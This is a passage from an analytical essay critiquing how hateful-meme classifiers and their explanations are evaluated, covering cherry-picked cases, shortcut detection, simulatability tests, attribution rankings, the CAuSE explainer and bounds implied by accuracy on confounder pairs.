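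Since the meme was the same both times, the examples probably made the difference, although running each version several times would help rule out random variation. The three examples may have been unsuitable, or any longer prompt might have had the same effect. This case doesn't show that examples usually do harm, and GPT-4o mini's recall rose from 51% to 57% when it received them.

The prompt without labeled examples still contained a sample answer, which labels an imaginary meme "non-hateful" with the justification that it "contains no offensive content and appears neutral". When Qwen2-7B failed to flag a meme that mocks a child with cancer, its justification was that the meme had no offensive or discriminatory content and appeared to be humorous. The similarity may be a coincidence, but if Qwen2-7B copied the sample, its justification reflects the prompt more than the meme. Researchers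 could test for copying by rewording the sample answer.

Chowdhury and colleagues also draw a general conclusion from a single miss. Qwen2-7B described the border agent and immigrants in a meme captioned as a family trip in Mexico, but called the meme harmless. The researchers attribute the model's low recall mainly to this tendency to miss hate that isn't explicit. But at a recall of 34%, it missed about 165 hateful memes, and one example isn't enough to show what most of them had in common.

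### What one case can establish

If editing a single meme shows that its correct label didn't depend on the offence, then the model isn't always right for the right reason. Finding one correct label that did depend on the offence doesn't prove that they all do, because the next may be right by accident.

A case can also suggest why a failure happened, and so which memes to test next, but it can't show how often the failure occurs. Even if the two antisemitic memes were a random sample and the verdicts on them were correct, one accident out of two would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 99% for the true rate. The paper doesn't say how the researchers chose the memes. The test set has 660 memes, but the six errors have index numbers between 32 and 93, so they may all come from the beginning of the set.

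Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn about this way of using examples. Someone who looks through many pictures or explanations can pick out striking ones without meaning to, and has many chances to favor the expected result. Visual explanations make the problem worse because they can feel convincing even when they don't describe the model. They cite an earlier study in which many attribution methods still produced nearly the same heatmap after researchers randomized the network's parameters.

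They recommend testing hypotheses that could turn out false, and show how to strengthen a vague one step by step. Applied to memes, the steps might look like this:

| Strength | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Very weak | The model understands antisemitic memes |
| Weak | Some antisemitic memes have "holocaust" in the top five |
| Average | Removing "holocaust" lowers the probability of "offensive" for memes that mock Holocaust victims |
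| Strong | It lowers the probability more for these memes than for other offensive memes, and more than removing an unrelated concept does |

The two antisemitic memes support only the weak hypothesis, which would probably hold for random lists too. The strong hypothesis could easily fail, so a successful test of it would be informative.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that causal methods come closer to this standard than many others but still have structural limits. It says that a falsifiable claim about a fault in a model needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention and clear criteria for success. The VisualBERT study falls short on at least the last requirement because it sets no minimum number of matches. It may also lack a stable causal unit if the vector called "holocaust" doesn't reliably represent the Holocaust.

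### Whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts

Someone who already suspects that a classifier relies on a name or a source tag can look for it in an explanation, but a shortcut nobody has thought of is harder to notice. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts in image classifiers.

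They added a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check whether a network had learned to rely on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to another class and counted how many switched to the signal's class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal.

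They then compared explanations of the two kinds of network. For X-rays of hands with a tag, they scored how closely each heatmap resembled one that highlights only the tag. The four methods' average scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 for the faulty network, but they still ranged from 0.46 to 0.61 for the normal network, which didn't rely on the tag. So a person who saw the tag highlighted could easily suspect a normal network of relying on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

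Adebayo and colleagues used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a network's output depends on a concept that a person has defined. It revealed the tag when they tested for it, but when they tested only ordinary medical concepts, they couldn't tell faulty networks' concept rankings from those of normal networks. The VisualBERT study's list of 18 themes has the same limitation. If VisualBERT relied on the color of the lettering or the length of the caption, five of the 18 themes would still fill the top five places.

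Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a classifier of dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible shortcuts and not others. These are the median ratings for the faulty networks:

| Explanation shown | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
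| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but without a warning the typical participant's rating never fell below the middle of the scale. Only participants who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty networks. The experiments used X-rays and images of dogs, so the numbers may not apply to memes, where the offence is often harder to see than a tag.

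*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion. It argues that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. Success also depends on how many explanations people examine and how they examine them.

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a method called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to examine a whole dataset instead of a few chosen images:

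1. A program computes a heatmap for every image in a class.
2. It groups similar heatmaps into clusters.
3. People look at each cluster and try to identify the strategy behind it.
4. They change the suspected feature and run the classifier again.

The method produced four clusters for the older classifier's horse pictures, including separate ones for the source tag in upright and in wide pictures. It also led the researchers to the padding around airplane pictures, a shortcut they had missed when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

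Clustering makes cherry-picking harder, since common strategies should show up whether or not anyone expects them. But a rare shortcut may not form its own cluster. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on small image datasets with very strong shortcuts and found that it struggled with complex features and with groups of very unequal size.

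Clustering heatmaps would also be harder with memes. The source tag produced similar heatmaps because it was usually in the same place, whereas "Mohammed" can occur anywhere in a caption. One could cluster the effects of words or concepts instead, but this would again miss any shortcut that isn't on the list of words or concepts.

### Safeguards for case studies

A random sample is the simplest remedy for cherry-picking. If someone drew 100 correct "hateful" labels at random and found that 20 were accidents, the 95% confidence interval for the model's accident rate would be about 13% to 29%, which is more useful than two examples. If 50 random cases contained no accidents, the rate could still be as high as about 6%. For GPT-4o mini without examples, sampling wouldn't be necessary, because a person could examine all 128 of its correct "hateful" labels.

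The researchers should also write down the reference concepts for each meme, the required number of matches, and how to treat irrelevant concepts in the top five before they see the model's lists. Otherwise it's tempting to add "violence" to the reference set after noticing it in the model's list.

Any such rule needs a comparison with chance. The calculation with random lists is a start, but it doesn't account for a model that ranks the same common concepts highly for every meme. A better test would compare each meme's list with the reference set of another offensive meme. If the lists match the wrong memes as often as the right ones, the matches provide no information about particular memes.

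Raters should work blind, for the same reason that Pfungst ran trials in which nobody present knew the answer. The people who list the offending factors shouldn't see the model's concepts or justification, because these could suggest factors they wouldn't have thought of. The paper on VisualBERT doesn't say whether whoever chose the reference concepts had already seen the rankings. Whoever compares the lists shouldn't know which come from the model and which are random. Two people should do each job independently, since even trained raters often disagree about what is wrong with a meme.

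Blind raters can agree perfectly on a justification that had nothing to do with how the classifier chose its label, so their ratings can't replace testing the classifier on edited memes. For each sampled meme that is offensive because of how its picture and caption combine, a tester needs at least three edits, one to the picture, one to the caption and one to an irrelevant detail.

Once a case has suggested a specific shortcut, a tester can measure its effect over many memes. The check that Adebayo and colleagues used for hospital tags would work for words too. The tester could add "Mohammed" to several hundred captions that the model considers harmless, in ways that people agree keep them harmless, and count how many labels change to "offensive". Adding other names to the same captions would show whether the effect is specific to "Mohammed".

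## Why accuracy cannot settle whether the reason was right

One direct way to measure what a classifier depends on is to add a name to several hundred captions and count how many labels change. Many studies measure agreement instead. They judge a classifier by how many of its labels are right, and an explanation by how well an observer can predict the classifier's output from it. When a label is right, they also assume that a good explanation of the meme is a good explanation of the label. Each of these conclusions can be false even when the agreement is nearly perfect.

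### Equal scores from different features

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data. These models may rely on different features, so they can behave differently on other data. Training usually starts from random values and goes through the examples in a random order, so even two runs with the same data and settings can produce different models.

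Suppose two runs on the Hateful Memes data produce two imaginary classifiers. One labels a meme hateful whenever its caption would be hateful over some picture. The other combines the caption with the picture, but lacks the background knowledge to recognize half of the multimodal hate. On 1,000 memes with the proportions of the official test set, they would get these numbers right (counting all unimodal hate as hate in the text):

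| Type of meme | Memes | Right, caption only | Right, both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal hate | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| Unimodal hate | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Confounder with a new picture | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Confounder with a new caption | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Random harmless meme | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |

Both classifiers have an accuracy of 80%, but 400 of the caption-only classifier's 500 correct "hateful" labels are right by accident, while none of the other classifier's 300 are. Choosing by F1 score for hateful memes would even lead to the wrong classifier, since the caption-only classifier scores 0.83 and the other scores 0.75.

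A breakdown of accuracy by meme type would distinguish these two, and researchers could publish one with no extra work. But it wouldn't expose a shortcut that works for all five types. If every hateful meme in the data happened to have slightly larger lettering, a classifier that used lettering size would classify every type perfectly.

Underspecification also limits what one can learn from a single trained model. *Seeing Through VisualBERT* used the same random seed, 42, in all its experiments, so its concept rankings describe one run. Another run might reach the same F1 of about 70% with a different top five concepts for each of the two antisemitic memes. Training the model ten times with different seeds and comparing the rankings would show how much they depend on chance.

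### Predicting the output from a list of concepts

The same study uses accuracy to judge explanations as well. In this test, an explanation is a list of all 18 concepts, sorted by RITE or by one of the six attribution methods. The researchers train a support vector machine, a fairly simple kind of classifier, to predict VisualBERT's label from the sorted list. They call it the simulator, and it receives each list in the form

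$$\hat X = \frac{1}{18}\sum_{i=1}^{18} 0.9^{\,i}\,\hat x_i,$$

where $\hat x_i$ represents the text of the concept in place $i$. The first concept counts with a weight of 0.9, the fifth with 0.59 and the last with 0.15. Every list contains the same 18 concepts, so only their order can help the simulator.

The researchers also compare each ranking with the one from RITE. For this they use Kendall's tau, which is the share of concept pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results, with tau averaged over the test memes:

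| Ranking | Kendall's tau with RITE | Simulator's F1 from the list alone |
|---|---|---|
| RITE | 1 | 0.46 |
| Saliency | 0.859 | 0.42 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.010 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.017 | 0.53 |
| DeepLIFT | −0.001 | 0.65 |
| Input times gradient | −0.001 | 0.67 |
| DeepSHAP | −0.003 | 0.68 |

A tau of 0.859 means that saliency and RITE put about 142 of the 153 possible pairs in the same order. Yet the simulator does worst with saliency's lists and best with DeepSHAP's, which match RITE's order on only about half of the pairs, as random lists would.

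If RITE measures what the label depends on, an explanation can help predict labels without identifying their causes. An explanation consisting only of the word "offensive" or "harmless" would let anyone predict the label perfectly but give no reason for it. Conversely, a list that correctly puts "holocaust" first doesn't show whether that concept raised or lowered the probability of "offensive", so an observer might still guess wrong.

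The simulator also misses information that its input contains. In one version of the test, it received only the vector $\hat m$, from which VisualBERT's small final network computes the label. A good enough simulator could predict every label from that vector, but this one reached an F1 of 0.62, lower than its score with DeepSHAP's list of concepts. Its scores therefore depend a lot on which patterns a support vector machine can find, as well as on how much information an explanation contains.

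In their appendix, the researchers warn against judging RITE by the simulator's scores. They say better scores for some attribution methods indicate more recognizable patterns, which may not reflect causes.

### Why the rankings might disagree

The researchers conclude from the low correlations with RITE that attribution methods don't guarantee causality. The conclusion is right in general, since two classifiers can have the same integrated gradients scores for the skunk and the compliment but respond differently when one of those inputs is removed. But the correlations are weak evidence for it, because two rankings can disagree even if both measure the same effects correctly.

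Path methods such as integrated gradients match RITE, except for the sign, when computed separately for each concept with a zero vector as the baseline. According to the paper's appendix, people usually treat all the concepts as one input and start from random baselines.

A random baseline can turn a concept's attribution score from positive to negative. In the worked example for RITE, "holocaust" had the vector (2, 0) and a weight of 0.8, so it added 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the score $z$. With a random baseline of (2.5, 0.5), whose numbers add up to 3, integrated gradients would credit the concept with 0.8 × (2 − 3) = −0.8. The calculation is correct, but it measures the effect of replacing one vector with another, which has little to do with removing the concept. *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* says that users need to choose baselines carefully because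 a baseline represents the absence of a feature.

Another possible cause is the sign of the scores. RITE is an absolute change, so it ranks a concept that strongly lowers the probability of "offensive" as high as one that strongly raises it. The researchers computed their attribution scores with the software library Captum, whose saliency function also returns absolute values by default. The other five methods keep the sign, according to Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*. The researchers may have removed the sign before ranking the concepts, but the paper doesn't mention this.

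If they did keep the sign, the low correlations are easy to explain. (The calculations in the rest of this subsection are not from the paper.) Take two concepts, and suppose that removing one of them has the larger effect, whatever its direction. RITE ranks this concept higher. A signed ranking does the same if the larger effect is positive, and reverses the order if it is negative. If a share $p$ of the effects is positive, regardless of their size, the expected correlation is

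$$\tau = p - (1-p) = 2p - 1.$$

When there are as many negative effects as positive ones, a method that measured every effect perfectly would have an expected tau of 0 with RITE. The five signed methods have tau values between −0.003 and 0.017.

A comparison of saliency with input times gradient makes this explanation more plausible. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the mixture $L = \sum_i w_i c_i$. Treating the weights as fixed, the gradient with respect to a single concept vector is $w_i g$. If one adds up the scores over all the numbers in that vector, the two methods give

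$$\text{saliency: } |w_i| \sum_k |g_k|, \qquad \text{input times gradient: } w_i\,(g \cdot c_i).$$

The sum in the saliency score is the same for every concept, so saliency ranks the concepts by their weights alone. Input times gradient also uses the concept's vector, and to a first approximation it equals the drop in output when the concept is removed. It should therefore match RITE at least as well as saliency does, apart from the sign. Yet saliency has a correlation of 0.859 with RITE, and input times gradient has one of −0.001.

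The researchers interpret their results differently, saying that simple methods align better with causality than complex ones. But they count input times gradient as a simple method, so simplicity doesn't explain the difference.

The sign might also help the simulator. Captum users have to choose which output to explain, and for a classifier they usually choose the predicted label. Anything that raises the probability of "offensive" lowers the probability of "not offensive" by the same amount. If "holocaust" always raises the probability of "offensive" and "funny" always lowers it, "holocaust" would come near the top of the list when the prediction is "offensive" and near the bottom when it is "not offensive". The simulator could then infer the predicted label from the order alone, because the method used that label to produce the order. Hase and colleagues, from whom the paper takes its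 definition of simulatability, adjust their measure for explanations that leak the label.

Both ideas about the sign are hypotheses, and they don't explain everything. GradientSHAP keeps the sign, but the simulator's F1 with its lists is only 0.45, perhaps because the method adds random noise. The researchers also turned off de-confounding for the attribution methods in this comparison, which might have lowered some correlations. A simple test would be to rank the concepts by the absolute values of the existing scores. If the sign is responsible, tau for input times gradient should rise from about zero to a high value, and the simulator should lose much of its advantage with DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and input times gradient.

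### CAuSE: copying labels and copying behavior

CAuSE, the successor to the VisualBERT study, is partly a response to the weakness of label agreement. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues want an explainer that gives the same labels as a frozen classifier and also reacts in the same way to changes inside it. For each meme, the process works as follows:

1. The frozen classifier turns the caption and picture into a vector $c$, and its final network turns $c$ into a label.
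2. A small network converts $c$ into a vector that GPT-2 accepts as the beginning of a text, and GPT-2 writes a sentence such as "offensive because it promotes harmful stereotypes".
3. For each position in the sentence, GPT-2 computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Another network, the aggregator, adds up these scores over all positions and converts the result into a vector of the same size as $c$.
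4. A copy of the classifier's final network turns this vector into a label.

The explainer learns by minimizing the sum of four losses,

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{text}} + \mathcal L_{\text{label}} + \mathcal L_{\text{swap}} + \mathcal L_{\text{weights}} .$$

The text loss rewards sentences that resemble reference explanations. The label loss is small when the copy's label probabilities are close to the classifier's. The swap loss is small when those probabilities stay close after some neurons in both final networks are set to values recorded from another meme. The last loss keeps the weights of the two networks similar.

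To test the result, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues trained a plain explainer on the text loss alone, and another on the text and label losses. They measured how often each explainer matched the classifier's labels. They also devised a measure called Counterfactual Consistency via Multimodal Representation (CCMR), which they compute in four steps:

1. For each test meme, find the most similar test meme that the classifier labels differently.
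2. Change the first meme's vector $c$ until the classifier gives it the other meme's label.
3. Give the changed vector to the explainer and record its label.
4. Compute the F1 score between the explainer's labels and the classifier's.

A changed vector may be unlike anything the explainer received in training, and then its sentence may not contain a label at all. The researchers therefore combine CCMR with the percentage of usable sentences by taking the harmonic mean of the two. These are the results for the Hateful Memes data:

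| Classifier | Explainer | F1 on ordinary labels | CCMR | Usable | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP+MFB | Plain | 99.00 | 83.00 | 10.20% | 18.16 |
| | CAuSE | 99.30 | 55.40 | 50.10% | 52.65 |
| VisualBERT | Plain | 99.50 | 38.15 | 39.58% | 38.85 |
| | CAuSE | 99.40 | 47.94 | 55.63% | 51.50 |
| FLAVA | Plain | 99.40 | 36.36 | 2.37% | 4.45 |
| | CAuSE | 99.30 | 49.68 | 16.76% | 25.06 |
| Qwen-VL | Plain | 68.60 | 38.49 | 99.03% | 55.43 |
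| | CAuSE | 70.60 | 49.28 | 100.00% | 66.02 |

Unlike VisualBERT, CLIP+MFB processes the picture and caption separately and combines them late. FLAVA and Qwen-VL are newer. The researchers replaced Qwen-VL's text output with a classification network.

For the first three classifiers, the plain explainer and CAuSE matched ordinary labels equally well and differed only on the test with changed vectors. For VisualBERT, the explainer trained on text and labels had an F1 of 100 on ordinary labels but a lower combined score (40.69) than CAuSE. The explainers had their highest combined scores on Qwen-VL, whose ordinary labels they matched worst. Agreement on ordinary labels evidently predicts poorly how an explainer will behave when something inside the classifier changes.

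The separate columns are less flattering to CAuSE than the combined score. With CLIP+MFB, the plain explainer has the higher CCMR, 83.00 against 55.40. CAuSE wins because it writes usable sentences about five times as often. Its CCMR on hateful memes is between 48 and 55 for all four classifiers. With two equally common labels, random answers would have an F1 of about 50. (An explainer that ignored the change would do much worse, since every changed vector has the opposite label from the original.)

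CAuSE generally does best, but FLAVA is an exception. There, the explainer trained on text and labels had a combined score of 45.23, compared with 25.06 for CAuSE, because 64% of the explainer's sentences were usable. There is no agreed standard for how much such results should count. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have no consensus on how to measure whether a high-level causal explanation is valid, and it tests more than thirty candidate measures on systems whose causal explanations are known.

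### Does the sentence give the reason?

Even a perfect match with the classifier's behavior wouldn't show that the written sentence is faithful. The copy of the final network receives a vector instead of the finished sentence, and that vector is computed from the scores of all the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, including the thousands that GPT-2 didn't output. Those scores could carry the information the copy needs even if the sentence is irrelevant.

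Bandyopadhyay and colleagues support CAuSE with a theorem that the explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier, which means roughly that matching interventions on the two have matching effects. Their proof relies on a lemma that the small network, GPT-2 and the aggregator together return the vector $c$ unchanged. They prove this lemma for an idealized case with two neurons. If $c$ does come back unchanged, the copy gets the same input as the original network and behaves the same way whatever sentence GPT-2 writes. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the sentence gives the right reason.

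The CCMR measure has the same limitation, because it checks only the label. An explainer could write "offensive because it promotes harmful stereotypes" about every vector that the classifier labels offensive, and another fixed sentence about the rest. It would get a perfect score without identifying what any meme's label depended on.

In the best example from Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, a classifier built on Qwen-VL is asked whether a photograph shows a storm, and it answers yes. The plain explainer refers to the sky above the clouds, which resembles the human explanation. CAuSE writes "yes because it is black and white". The researchers suggest that the classifier may be taking a shortcut by relying on the lack of color instead of the dark clouds.

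That would be a useful discovery, but the sentence only suggests it. One could test it by adding color to the photograph, turning photographs of calm weather black and white, and running the classifier on the altered images. The paper reports no such test. Two people rated how coherently the explanations justified the classifier's answer, and this one got a high rating for exposing the shortcut. The raters could judge whether the sentence made sense as a reason for the answer, but not whether the classifier had used that reason.

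The opposite problem occurs with an antisemitic meme that VisualBERT correctly labeled offensive. CAuSE generated an explanation saying that the meme promotes negative stereotypes about Muslims. The researchers say that CAuSE predicted the right class for the wrong reasons, but two things could have happened. VisualBERT may have treated the meme as an attack on Muslims, in which case the explanation is faithful and the label is right by accident. Or VisualBERT may have responded to the antisemitism, and CAuSE described this badly. The labels match in both cases, so the match can't show which one happened.

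The researchers also had a multimodal language model rank the explanations of VisualBERT's labels by comparing them with the output of LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. This at least compares the wording with evidence about the classifier. The scores differed little on the memes. CAuSE averaged 1.08 points, the plain explainer 0.98 and the explainer trained on text and labels 0.93, where 1 would mean no preference.

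### Inferring the reason from a correct label

CAuSE learns from reference explanations, but nobody has a collection of a classifier's true reasons. For the offensive memes, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues had GPT-4o write explanations based on the caption, an automatic description of the picture and a list of things recognized in it. They trained CAuSE on these explanations only for memes that the classifier had labeled correctly. For the rest, they trained it only to reproduce the classifier's label.

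The researchers say this filter ensures that CAuSE learns to explain the classifier's actual predictions. It does prevent obvious contradictions, such as an explanation of why a meme is offensive attached to the label "not offensive". But relying on it means assuming that whenever the classifier was right, it was right for the reason in GPT-4o's reference explanation, and a correct label doesn't show that.

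Suppose a text-only classifier labels the skunk meme offensive. The label is correct, so the meme passes the filter, and the explainer learns to write that the caption compares someone to a skunk, even though the classifier never received the picture. The explainer can learn to write this whenever $c$ indicates the compliment about smell, so it might mention a skunk when the picture shows roses. For 400 of the 500 correct "hateful" labels from the imaginary caption-only classifier above, the explainer would learn a reason the label didn't depend on.

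The reference explanations may not give the right reason for the meme. Three evaluators rated GPT-4o's explanations for 200 memes and found 49% highly relevant, 33% partly relevant and 18% not relevant, with only moderate agreement (kappa of 0.44). For the offensive memes in the test set, people had to edit 297 of the 596 explanations. These edits help the references explain what makes each meme offensive, but don't bring them closer to what the classifier used.

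The filter also gives the explainer no human-style reasons for incorrect labels, and only reasons meant to fit the meme for correct ones. If a shortcut produces both correct and incorrect labels, the reference texts would not describe it. The storm example shows that CAuSE can still depart from human explanations, but the text loss penalizes this during training.

An intervention would be a better filter. For a hateful meme with benign confounders, developers would use the human-style explanation only if the classifier's label changes for each confounder. This would exclude the text-only classifier's label on the skunk meme, which stays the same when the caption appears over roses. The filter would leave fewer memes for training and still admit some labels that are right by accident, but it would at least test whether the label depends on both the picture and the caption. Developers who reward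 a VLM only for correct labels face a similar problem, since the reward reinforces whatever explanation came before the label.

### What accuracy does establish

Accuracy on hateful memes sets an upper limit on how often a classifier can be right about them for the right reason, because the label must at least be correct. Without examples, GPT-4o mini had a recall of 51% on the memes Chowdhury and colleagues used, so it could have labeled at most 51% of the hateful memes correctly for the right reason. Accuracy also shows how many memes a platform would misjudge if the memes it receives resemble those in the test set, and a platform may reasonably care about that whatever the classifier's reasons were.

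A high score can also provide a lower limit, if the test set makes shortcuts costly. Take pairs that consist of a hateful meme and its image confounder, which share a caption but have opposite labels. Let $a$ be the accuracy on all memes in these pairs, $b$ the share of pairs with two correct labels and $n$ the share with none. The remaining pairs have one correct label each, so

$$a = b + \frac{1 - b - n}{2}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad b = 2a - 1 + n \;\ge\; 2a - 1.$$

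A classifier that is 90% accurate on the pairs gets both labels right in at least 80% of them. Unless it is guessing, it can't do this for any pair without using the picture. Random guessing would get both labels right in a quarter of the pairs, and the untrained models that Saha and colleagues tested on their pairs from the Hateful Memes data did no better.

The lower limit is much weaker when the pairs are mixed with other memes. ProKDA, the most accurate program in the comparison of scores on the Hateful Memes benchmark, labeled 83.5% of the memes correctly. If the test set has 1,000 memes and contains the hateful original of each of its 200 image confounders, ProKDA must have been right about at least 235 of the 400 memes in these pairs, even if it was right about all 600 others. At least 35 pairs therefore have two correct labels. The other correct labels could all come from captions.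 In the worst case, ProKDA labeled all 500 hateful memes correctly, and 365 of those labels were accidents. The real number is probably far lower, which the accuracy on complete pairs could show but the total score can't.

A classifier that treats compliments about smell as insults unless the picture shows flowers could still get the skunk pair right. A stricter test would give each hateful meme five harmless versions with different pictures and count a success only if the classifier gets all six memes right. For the skunk meme, the pictures could be roses, fresh bread, clean laundry, a candle and a cup of coffee. An exception for flowers wouldn't be enough to pass, and random guessing would succeed only about 1.6% of the time.
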